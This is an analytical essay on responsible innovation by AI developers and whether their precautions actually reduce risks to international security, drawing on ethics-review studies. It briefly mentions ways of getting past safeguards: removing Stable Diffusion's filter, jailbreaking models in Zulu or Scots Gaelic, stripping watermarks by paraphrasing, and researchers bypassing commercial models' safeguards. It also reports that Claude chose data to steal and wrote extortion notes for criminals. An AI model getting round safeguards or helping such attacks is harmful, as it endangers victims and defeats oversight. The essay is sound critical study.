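# Responsible innovation by AI developers and its effect on risks to international security

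## What is responsible innovation, and what does it have to do with international security?

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing technology in which researchers and companies try to foresee the benefits and harms of their work and adjust what they build and release accordingly. The phrase spread through European research policy in the early 2010s, and nanotechnology was one of the first fields where the approach was tried. For a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), it can mean writing down the likely social effects of a project before it starts, testing a model for dangerous abilities, delaying a release or turning away a customer.

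Responsible innovation matters to international security because soldiers, propagandists and criminals can use AI products that were not designed as weapons, such as chatbots, voice generators and camera drones. These products come from the civilian AI community, which is made up of the people and organisations in companies, universities and civil society that research, build or deploy AI for non-military purposes. Developers have adopted many precautions against such uses, but it is much easier to show that a precaution exists than that it has made any attack rarer.

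### What the term means

*A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013), written by an official in the European Commission's research department, contains the definition that later authors often cite. It defines responsible innovation as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another's concerns, so that both the process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In the chapter, ethically acceptable products comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its safety rules. Sustainable products contribute to the EU's economic, social and environmental objectives, and socially desirable products serve aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

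People disagree about what a good outcome is, so von Schomberg ties his definition of responsible innovation to the EU's treaties, arguing that Europeans have already agreed on some goals democratically. This argument is weaker outside the EU. Developers in California or Hangzhou never agreed to the EU's goals, and the goals von Schomberg draws from the Treaty do not include peace between states.

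Von Schomberg uses an early eighteenth-century example to show what is new about responsible innovation. The priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão offered the king of Portugal a flying machine, and warned that criminals would use it to flee abroad. The king gave Gusmão the sole right to develop it and threatened copyists with death. Responsibility here meant restricting an invention to people trusted to use it, and von Schomberg sees the same thinking in nuclear non-proliferation, which leaves the weapons with a few supposedly responsible governments. Anyone can buy modern consumer products, so regulators check the product and mostly ignore the buyer. AI fits neither model well, because companies sell it like a consumer good but much of the harm depends on who uses it.

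The failures von Schomberg had in mind also happened without anyone intending harm. The Dutch government, for instance, spent 300 million euros over 15 years on electronic patient records, but the senate rejected the project in 2011 over privacy questions that its designers had left until late. He concluded that an ethics of individual intentions does not suit innovation, where harm is usually a side effect of what many people do together. His account does not cover a difficulty that arises in security, where a hostile intelligence service does not want to become responsive to anybody and the developer has to guess at its plans without consulting it.

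Von Schomberg conceded that responsible innovation had no agreed definition, and *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues) says the concept "lacks definition and clarity". *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) gives more practical guidance, based partly on work with a publicly funded British geoengineering project. It sets out four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The AI company testing practices described in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) offer an example of each.

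- **Anticipation** is asking systematically what could happen. Before a release, a company may have biosecurity specialists write questions and model answers, then score how much its model knows that would help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Reflexivity** is examining one's own assumptions. When OpenAI assessed its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, its testers looked for malware and misleading political content. Among the misuses that turned up after release was spam for a dubious medical product, which they had not expected. A company that asks why its testers missed this is being reflexive.
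- **Inclusion** is bringing in people from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have invited external specialists to take part in red-teaming, in which experts or other AI systems probe a model for harmful abilities and weak protections. This is a narrow sort of inclusion, since it leaves out the voters and civilians who would suffer the harm.
- **Responsiveness** is changing course. A company that finds dangerous answers can add a filter, repeat the red-teaming to see whether the filter holds, and put off the launch if it does not.

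The practical effect of responsible innovation depends mostly on responsiveness, because a company can forecast, reflect and consult at length and still release the product as originally planned.

### Two meanings of dual use

Writers on AI and security often call the technology "dual-use", but they do not all mean the same thing. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it for anything with both civilian and military applications. In wider debates, it now covers any technology with a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary use that its makers did not intend.

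The two meanings overlap only partly. An army that plans its food deliveries with commercial software is making military use of a civilian product, but may not be harming anyone. Someone who fakes a recording by cloning a politician's voice does harm that has nothing to do with the military. Camera drones fit both meanings. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. For civilian AI, it makes sense for the term to cover both military and harmful uses, because developers have to think about both.

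Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI differs in three ways from other products that are dual-use in this sense, such as machetes and cars, including the Toyota pick-up trucks that became the favourite vehicle of the terrorist organisation ISIS. AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets attackers work at much larger scale, and may open new ways of doing harm. As an example of the last, they cite an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design new toxic molecules. The argument is solid for propaganda and hacking, where the AI's output is most of what the attacker needs. It is weaker for physical weapons, because an attacker with a design still needs materials, money and laboratory skill.

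### Misuse, accidents and structural change

Civilian AI can damage relations between states, or the stability of one state, without anyone intending it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore sort the risks by how the harm occurs, using a distinction common in writing on AI risk.

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a technology for harm its makers did not intend. Just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, during the quiet period when parties are supposed to stay out of the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate denied it at once, but the clip went viral, and a Russia-friendly rival won. Researchers still dispute whether the clip changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it. Even so, the case shows how someone could use an ordinary audio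 tool to try to sway an election that affects a country's foreign alignment.

Accidental risk arises when a system is used as intended but has harmful effects that nobody intended. For example, chatbots sometimes give false answers in fluent prose. These answers are already spreading across the internet, where they make it harder for people to know what is true or to trust what officials tell them. In a hypothetical scenario, a cyberattack paralyses much of a country's economy, and citizens who distrust their government have already decided which foreign state is to blame. The government would then find it harder to wait for evidence before responding, which could lead to escalation.

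Structural risk arises when AI progress as a whole changes economies, politics or rivalry between states in harmful ways. As general-purpose models improved, governments came to see them as a source of military and economic power. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and China responded in part with a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls. Relations between the two nuclear powers became more strained, though no chatbot had malfunctioned and no criminal had misused one. A test or filter at a single company would probably not have prevented this, although Boulanin and colleagues hold that responsible innovation can help with most risks of each type.

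### Where crime ends and international security begins

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to carry out parts of an extortion campaign. The model chose which data to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the threatening notes. On its face this is a matter for the police, however sophisticated the tool. It would become a matter of international security if it affected how states treat one another or whether a state can keep functioning.

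The United Nations' *Agenda for Disarmament*, which Secretary-General António Guterres announced in 2018, suggests several factors that can make a cyberattack a matter of international security. One is the target, since attacks on hospitals and electrical grids can kill people and disable a society. Another is the role of governments. The General Assembly has backed recommendations that states should not knowingly support cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts of this kind. Mistaken blame also matters. Attackers can route an operation through computers in a third country, and a victim that accuses the wrong government may retaliate against it. Even a purely criminal attack could therefore start a crisis between states.

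Whether an act is a matter of international security depends on who is behind it and what follows from it, and the same AI system may be involved either way. A developer that sees a user asking for help with ransomware usually cannot tell whether the user is a petty extortionist or works for an intelligence service, so it has to apply much the same precautions to both.

### How the idea reached AI

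Scientists had claimed a role in disarmament long before AI became an issue. The UN agenda describes the 1955 appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which led scientists, some of them veterans of the Manhattan Project, to campaign against nuclear weapons. According to *Securing Our Common Future* (2018) by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Guterres launched the agenda on 24 May 2018. At the launch, he pledged to work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation for peaceful purposes. That December, a United Nations (2018) article said more bluntly that innovators should "think before they code".

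The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) turned the pledge into a proposal about AI, then mainly military AI. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) began with the problems of conventional arms control. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, but in 2020 they still disagreed about what such weapons were. The technology was advancing faster than the talks, and the major powers were reluctant to limit themselves. They argued that responsible innovation could work "upstream", during research and development, through ethics boards, guidelines, codes of conduct, industry standards, impact assessments and training. Because this approach imposed no binding rules, wary governments and companies might at least take part.

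That last advantage is also the main weakness. SIPRI admitted that the approach has no harmonised means of enforcement and that some problems need a response from governments. A month after SIPRI's proposal, *Envisioning Sustainable Security* (2020), by the advocacy group Article 36, called the promotion of responsible innovation "no substitute for political action, laws and policies". It also invited diplomats to ask whether some weapons technologies should be introduced at all. Developers' impact assessments rarely address that question, because someone has usually decided to build the technology before the assessment takes place.

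In November 2022 the Council of the EU agreed to fund a three-year project by SIPRI and UNODA, and the focus moved from military AI to the misuse of civilian AI. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the reason was that people working on civilian AI were too often unaware of the security risks and unsure what they could do about them. The project held workshops for students and produced UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (July 2025), which explains to practitioners how to assess and reduce the risk that irresponsible actors will divert or misuse their work.

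The report by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink followed in November 2025. It draws on exchanges with more than 200 experts and covers accidental and structural risks as well as misuse, the project's original concern. It is the fullest account of the subject so far, but the project's purpose was to promote responsible innovation, which is a reason to look closely at the report's optimism. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink moved closer to the critics on one point, concluding that self-governance by the AI community will not be enough and that governments need to ensure minimum standards.

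### How worried the experts are

For the same report, Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The table shows how many experts chose each level.

| Misuse of AI for | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes (surveillance, deception, persuasion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
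| Cyberattacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Physical attacks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Fourteen of 15 experts gave political misuse the top rating, 9 of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and only 1 of 14 gave it to physical attacks. The average ratings were roughly 4.9, 4.4 and 3.7 respectively, so most of the group was quite worried even about physical attacks. The experts differed more on whether generative AI had created new threats or mainly enlarged old ones. Nine of 14 called it game-changing in the digital domain, 8 of 15 in the political domain, and 3 of 11 in the physical domain.

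These numbers are very small, and the organisers invited the participants rather than choosing them at random. Even in a random sample, 9 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths of all experts. The gap between political misuse and physical attacks is too wide to be explained by that uncertainty, but the gap between political misuse and cyberattacks may not be. The project's events ran from 2022 to 2025, so all the ratings predate the much stronger models of 2026.

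Boulanin and colleagues also noticed that AI specialists tended to stress what was new about a threat, whereas specialists in a field such as biosecurity compared it with earlier technologies and worried less. A different mix of participants could therefore have produced a different ranking. Ratings of concern also don't measure actual harm. Many analysts feared that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections, but the same report acknowledges that it did not seem to affect their outcomes dramatically. The report attributes this partly to precautions by industry and policymakers, a claim that needs evidence of its own.

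The precautions open to developers fall into eight groups:

- impact statements and ethics reviews, in which researchers set out the likely social effects of their work and others may check them;
- tests for dangerous abilities, and the frontier safety frameworks in which companies publish what they test for and what they will do about the results;
- safeguards on AI services, such as filters, identity checks and usage monitoring;
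- staged release, which gives a few chosen users a model before everyone else;
- decisions about publishing code, research findings and open weights (the parameters that let anyone run and modify a model);
- codes of conduct and voluntary pledges;
- measures to keep civilian AI out of weapons and wars;
- training for students and staff.

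## How could a developer's precautions prevent harm, and what would count as proof?

A developer's precaution prevents an attack only if several things happen in turn. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes persuasive emails. Its staff must realise that criminals could use the model for spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one victim. The company must then add a filter, the filter must block a criminal's request, and the criminal must find no other tool that could write the email.

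A developer's staff may not think of a given misuse. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) want developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities before release, but they warn that no assessment will be complete, because the uses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee.

A company can also know about a danger and carry on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. This was an accident rather than misuse, but a company can override a warning about misuse for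 the same reasons.

Safeguards can also fail. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. People blocked by one company can also go to another, and this gets easier as training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

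### A formula for the chain

A simple formula shows how the losses at each step combine:

R = f × a × s × (1 − d)

- R is the share of expected harm that the precaution avoids.
- f is the share of harmful uses that the developer foresees.
- a is the chance that this foresight changes the developer's decision.
- s is the share of attempts that the resulting safeguard stops.
- d is the share of blocked users who substitute, meaning that they switch to another tool that serves the same purpose.

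Suppose, for illustration, that f = 0.6, a = 0.5, s = 0.8 and d = 0.5. Then R = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, so the precaution avoids 12 per cent of the expected harm. If only a tenth of blocked users substitute (d = 0.1), R rises to 0.216. The precaution's benefit nearly doubles even though the company does nothing differently, because the benefit also depends on what other developers offer.

With the original numbers, a perfect filter (s = 1) would raise R only from 0.12 to 0.15. If the company instead kept the imperfect filter but always acted on what it foresaw (a = 1), R would rise to 0.24.

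Each share must also weight attempts by the harm they would do, which ordinary usage statistics do not. A filter might stop 90 per cent of attempts by casual users and 20 per cent of attempts by skilled ones. If casual users make nine in ten attempts, the company can truthfully report that it stops 83 per cent of all attempts. But if skilled users would do nine tenths of the damage, the attempts it stops account for only 27 per cent of the expected harm.

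The factors may also depend on one another. Skilled attackers are probably better at getting past a filter and at finding a substitute. A stricter filter may drive more people to other tools, raising d along with s. Multiplying a filter's success rate in a laboratory by a substitution rate from a survey of ordinary users could therefore give a badly wrong answer.

The formula underestimates the benefit of precautions in some respects. Monitoring can catch a misuse that nobody foresaw, and an attacker who has to use a worse tool may do less damage or take longer. The formula also leaves out the good uses that a restriction blocks, which can outnumber the bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff." For example, when they wrote, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They think restrictions on what AI can do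 are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough and there is a targeted way to intervene.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a precaution works can rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | An organisation has said what it will do | Whether anyone acts on it |
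| Behaviour changed | People made a different decision | Whether the decision hindered an attacker |
| A capability was denied | Attackers do worse with the protected system | Whether they can get the same help elsewhere, and whether attacks become rarer |
| Harm fell | Attacks became rarer or less damaging | Whether the precaution was the cause |

Boulanin and colleagues list twelve AI companies that had published safety frameworks by 2025, but a policy may have little effect on the people it is meant for. Owen, Pansera and colleagues studied a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (2021). Responsible innovation was well established inside the council by 2013, when it published a policy on the subject. In the universities, the researchers found some experiments but limited uptake,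 because the policy conflicted with other ideas about what scientists are responsible for and how they should work.

Several large companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Boulanin and colleagues that their safeguards had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. This is some evidence that the safeguards denied people a capability, but the companies were reporting on themselves and could count only the misuse they noticed. A stronger test would give one group the protected model, a second group an unprotected version and a third group only the other tools available to them, then compare how well each group did at a harmless stand-in for an attack. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguards would stop an attacker or just lead them to use another tool.

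Evidence that precautions reduced harm is the rarest kind, partly because the worst attacks are so infrequent. Suppose that, without precautions, catastrophic attacks would occur at random, once every ten years on average. There would be a 37 per cent chance of a decade without one. If precautions halved the rate, that chance would rise to 61 per cent. A decade without a catastrophic attack is therefore less than twice as likely if the precautions work as if they do nothing, so it is only weak evidence that they work.

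Frequent crimes such as phishing give researchers more cases to count, but attackers hide their methods and companies hide their defences. In closed-door talks, company representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that publishing details of tests and safeguards could help malicious users get around them. They preferred to share the details with other companies and government agencies. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the results without those details.

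There is usually no control group, because a company protects a model for all its users at once. Other defences also change in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's computers (initial harm) and sells the secrets to a foreign state, which copies a weapon (impact). The AI developer acts mainly on development and diffusion. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot phishing, restrict access to its secrets or plant false documents among them. If fewer secrets leak, any of these measures or the developer's precautions could be the reason. Similarly, several groups could claim credit for the limited effect of AI on the 2024 elections.

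Finally, an attack that did not happen leaves no record. Counting the requests in a refusal log does not measure how many attacks were prevented, because some of the people refused were students or novelists, and the log does not include what the real attackers did next.

The closest thing to proof that a safeguard prevents harm would be a fall in a common, well-recorded crime only among users who received the safeguard before others did. Court records or seized devices could also show that attackers asked a model for help, were refused and gave up their plan.

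### Can the same cure work for every risk?

Under the heading "Different diagnostics, same cure", Boulanin and colleagues make the much broader claim that responsible innovation could prevent or mitigate most of the risks that civilian AI poses to peace and security. In one place they write "most, if not all".

Boulanin and colleagues favor responsible innovation mainly because the method does not depend on the technology or the type of risk, so it suits a chatbot as well as a drone. The work also starts before deployment, and because it follows no fixed set of rules, it can guide developers where the law is unclear. They add that experts need not agree on which risks are most serious, since developers can work on one without neglecting another. This last point is harder for a small firm to accept than for Google. The small and medium-sized companies they consulted said they lacked the money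 and staff for thorough risk assessments.

Boulanin and colleagues caution that responsible innovation is not a "cure-all" and that a developer who looks at only one set of risks will not automatically deal with the others. The methods are still new, and companies find it hard to say, for instance, at what point a model "significantly" helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies' commitments also shift with markets and politics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed to release their own products, and in 2025 Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from caution but each company has a reason to move first.

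Even with these caveats, the argument is incomplete. A method that applies to any risk may help a developer foresee it, which raises f, but the developer may not act, may have no means of reducing the risk, or may have its work undone by others. "Mitigate" is also a weak standard, because a precaution that avoided 1 per cent of the harm would meet it.

The gap matters most for structural risks, which arise from the progress of AI as a whole. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations the danger would be much the same if one person or company behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise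 quickly and completely or not at all, and on a prominent but disputed account this helped cause the war.

Rivalry between states is the structural risk that a single developer can do least about. AI might, for example, help one country track another's missiles and submarines so closely that the second country fears losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, the second country would then be under pressure to strike first. A company can refuse to work on such a system, but a determined government can hire another company or build it itself, so d may be close to 1. A company with skills that nobody else has can at least delay the system by refusing. Deciding whether to publish advanced models is also difficult. Boulanin and colleagues point out that publishing them could help armed forces and malicious groups catch up, while withholding them could make weaker states feel threatened and look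 for other ways to exert power.

A developer has more influence over trust in information. If its chatbot produced 40 per cent of the false AI-written text online, halving the chatbot's errors would cut the total by a fifth, as long as nothing else changed. The developer could also watermark the chatbot's text by making the model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect. But Anderljung and Hazell note that someone could remove the watermark by having another AI system paraphrase the text. Trust may also not recover in proportion to the drop in false text, since people who have learned to doubt what they read may keep doubting it even when it is true.

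A precaution against misuse can worsen the risk of concentrated power. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and ban customers, but it also keeps control of a technology that others may come to depend on. Bernardi and colleagues list wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of releasing model weights, and the loss of safeguards among the drawbacks. A developer can reduce this risk by sharing access or accepting outside control, but doing so may conflict with its profits and its security measures.

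A developer can address some structural problems on its own. Boulanin and colleagues warn that the low pay and poor conditions of data workers in the Global South could feed social unrest, and a developer can improve the terms on which it buys their labour. They also cite research showing that users could get past a model's safety training by writing in languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A developer can respond by training and testing its model in more languages.

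It is therefore plausible that careful developers could prevent many kinds of misuse and accident through responsible innovation alone. It could reduce the risks from rivalry between states only if many companies and governments change course together. Boulanin and colleagues accept this when they call for internationally coordinated minimum standards. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that rivals can sometimes reach such agreements. Responsible innovation could supply the content of an agreement, such as the tests every developer must run, but states would have to make it binding.

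### Vagueness and politics

Scholars of science policy raised doubts about responsible innovation well before anyone applied it to AI and security. Three of its own proponents, Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, wrote in *Responsible research and innovation* (2012) that it lacked a definition and that its practice and motivation were unclear.

*An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) recounts how the European Commission turned responsible innovation into five "keys", namely gender, open access, science communication, ethics and public engagement. Most of these were topics that its staff already worked on. A sixth key, governance, was dropped because it seemed too hard to implement. The Commission set aside 462 million euros for the programme, but the ambition to change how innovation works was largely lost, and critics called the concept an "empty signifier". The open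 access key could even be counterproductive for security, because a researcher who gets credit for open access has a reason to publish a finding that a security reviewer would want to hold back.

Supporters of responsible innovation can answer that its looseness is useful, because a method for new technologies has to adapt to them. Boulanin and colleagues present the lack of a single recipe as a strength. This is a fair defence, but looseness also makes the method harder to test. If any consultation or checklist counts as responsible innovation, no result can show that responsible innovation failed.

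Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, made a different criticism, that advocates of responsible innovation ignore power. They call for everyone with a stake to deliberate together, but say little about who sets the terms or what happens when interests conflict. They also treat deliberation as neutral, although from the start it disadvantages people who care more about economic gain than about ethics. Unlike elected representatives, the participants also have no authority to enforce their conclusions.

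Van Oudheusden's main example is NanoSoc, a project that began in Flanders in 2006. Social scientists brought nanotechnology researchers from two institutes together with citizens and other interested groups, and asked them which developments were likely and which were desirable. The organisers valued the exchange of views, but many scientists and industry representatives mainly wanted to influence policy. Some participants resisted the format despite appeals to cooperate, while some of the scientists stayed enthusiastic to the end. Van Oudheusden concluded that the project had no tangible effect on strategic decisions at either institute, which the organisers acknowledged as a shortcoming. Nobody carried out a formal follow-up study, so his conclusion is an informed judgement.

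Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten replied to such criticism seven years later. They conceded that uptake had been patchy and that many projects had run alongside the technical research without changing it. But they argued that responsible innovation had been political from the beginning, because it challenged the assumption that innovation is good in itself. They thought it should make room for open disagreement as well as consensus. They also pointed to the community of researchers and practitioners that had formed around it.

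The reply deals with the charge of ignoring politics better than with the problem of enforcement. Van Oudheusden's own remedy was to connect deliberation to formal, representative policymaking, because the larger decisions are made outside the laboratory. Deliberation has the same limit inside AI companies. Staff who worked on safety and risk evaluation at OpenAI could object but could not make the company wait, and according to Boulanin and colleagues, many of them left after the launch of ChatGPT because they disagreed with the company about how much care it was taking.

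## Do impact statements and ethics reviews change what researchers do?

Reviewers at academic conferences often have more leverage than staff who object to a product inside an AI company, because computer scientists build their careers largely on conference papers and reviewers help decide which ones are accepted. Since 2020, several AI and security conferences have used this leverage to make researchers consider the harm their work could do. Researchers have changed what they write much more often than what they build. Reviewing projects before they are funded seems more promising, although the evidence comes mainly from researchers who went through such reviews.

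### Where ethics enters conference review

Authors submit a finished paper to a conference. Typically three to five reviewers score it and write comments. The authors can respond in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. The conference's chairs then accept or reject the paper. Authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference.

Conferences have added ethics to peer review in several ways. Some require an impact statement, and others give authors a checklist, which may include a question about whether they discussed possible negative effects. Reviewers can also flag a paper by ticking a box to say that it raises an ethical concern, and the paper may then go to an ethics panel.

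*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 20 security researchers, some of whom had chaired conferences or ethics panels. Three of the four leading computer security conferences have an ethics panel. One or two panel members read each flagged paper and send questions to its authors. The panel then makes a recommendation, but the conference chairs decide. Occasionally they publish a disputed paper with a note about its ethics on the first page. Papers that nobody flags don't normally reach the panel, so a possible misuse can go unexamined if no technical reviewer thinks of it. One interviewee suggested that panels should also read a random sample of papers.

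### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, required every paper to include an impact statement covering good and bad effects. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Around 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for papers on applications.

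Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this count a crude proxy. Misuse does not seem to have been a major theme. Across all the statements, "malicious" appeared 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times, compared with 403 for "privacy".

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements. Some authors left out negative effects. Others wrote that the effects were hard to discuss because they depended on how people applied the work. The conference had also sent mixed messages. It assured authors in its list of frequently asked questions that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but warned in its call for papers that a paper could be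 rejected on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS did not require impact statements to be thorough, and authors had little reason to do more than was required. In a small survey of 50 researchers, most of them NeurIPS authors, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement and almost half had spent less than one. Still, 16 per cent had asked someone outside the team for help. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

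NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues warn against judging impact statements on a single year in which authors had few examples to follow. A more basic problem is that the statements cannot show whether writing them led anyone to change a project, because authors generally wrote them after the research was over and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no statement.

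Later evidence from AI music research, a smaller field, suggests that neither optional nor compulsory ethics statements guarantee much thought. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 133 papers at one 2024 music conference used an optional extra page for ethics. Six of the 37 only reported a university board's approval. At another conference, where a statement was compulsory, 49 of 50 AI papers had one, but many stuck to the wording of the guidelines and said little beyond where the funding and participants came from. Of the 29 statements at the first conference that discussed harm, only five mentioned voice imitation, the capability used to make the fake recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

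### What authors did after a flag

A reviewer's flag is harder to ignore than a blank section because it points to a concern about a particular paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happened after reviewers flagged papers at ICLR, another leading AI conference. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

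The researchers identified 2,498 papers with an ethics flag among 47,893 submissions to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. In total, 1,857 flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a large publication database for later versions of these papers, allowing for changes to titles and author lists, and compared the most promising matches by hand. They found 446 resubmissions. For each one, they found the passage that had worried the reviewer and checked what the authors had done about it.

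| Change on the flagged point | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly new wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changed methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

The 76 substantive changes included removing information that identified people, adding safety tests, obtaining consent and restricting access to data. In the 153 cases of new wording, the authors rewrote their claims or their discussion of harms but did not change the work itself.

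Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions in the rebuttal, when reviewers could still raise their scores, but left them out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, while the others had written about technical matters, so new reviewers at the next conference might never mention it. Three authors agreed to be interviewed. One compared peer review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. Another thought several criticisms were fair but that the main one was about presentation.

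The figure of 17 per cent covers only papers that reappeared in public, and the researchers traced only about a quarter of the 1,857. It therefore leaves out any dangerous project that an author abandoned because of a flag, which would be the review system's greatest success. The true share of substantive changes could range from 4 per cent, if none of the untraced papers changed, to 80 per cent, if all of them were dropped or repaired because of the flag, though neither extreme is likely.

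The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted. It did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, which also change between submissions, so the flags may not have caused all 76 changes. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the research did not need to change. The results for the 446 papers combine concerns about privacy, fairness, consent and harmful uses, so they do not show how authors respond to concerns about misuse in particular. Three interviews from 25 invitations are too few to show what authors in general think.

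Even so, the study is the best evidence available on whether authors act on flags once the reviewers who raised them no longer have power over the paper. Based on its result, its main recommendation is that authors tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and what they did about it, and that an independent ethics reviewer then reassess the concern. This would remove the advantage of resubmitting a paper until reviewers miss the problem, but it would not help with authors who publish the paper on their own website.

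### Naming a danger without reducing it

Research on automated hacking bears more directly on international security. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A criminal who obtained such an agent could use it to attack systems without permission. Happe and Cito had themselves written one of the field's earliest papers.

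They found that 31 of the papers (57 per cent) acknowledged dual use, but only eight (15 per cent) reported a concrete step to reduce misuse, such as restricting access to the agent or advising defenders on how to deal with AI attackers. Seven of those eight were among the 31 that acknowledged dual use. On these numbers, *a*, the chance that foresight changes a decision, is lower than *f*, the share of harmful uses that developers foresee.

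The researchers were much more careful about safety in their own laboratories. In 49 of the papers they described measures to stop the agent from causing accidents during the experiment, such as isolating it from other computers or having a person approve its actions. Those measures have no effect when someone else runs the agent, and in 21 cases the researchers had made the code public. In nine cases they had deliberately bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, and none of those nine papers reported telling the model's developer.

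The audit measures what authors reported, which may be less than what they did. In 23 papers they didn't mention whether the code was available, and some of them may have held it back out of caution. Happe and Cito therefore also made a more generous count, in which any unreleased code or general security advice qualified as a countermeasure. Even by that standard, 16 of the 54 papers had none. Authors who acknowledged dual use were more likely to offer at least general advice to defenders (52 per cent against 9 per cent), so requiring authors to write about dual use may do some good. However, those who acknowledged it may have been more careful to begin with.

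### Stricter rules at security conferences

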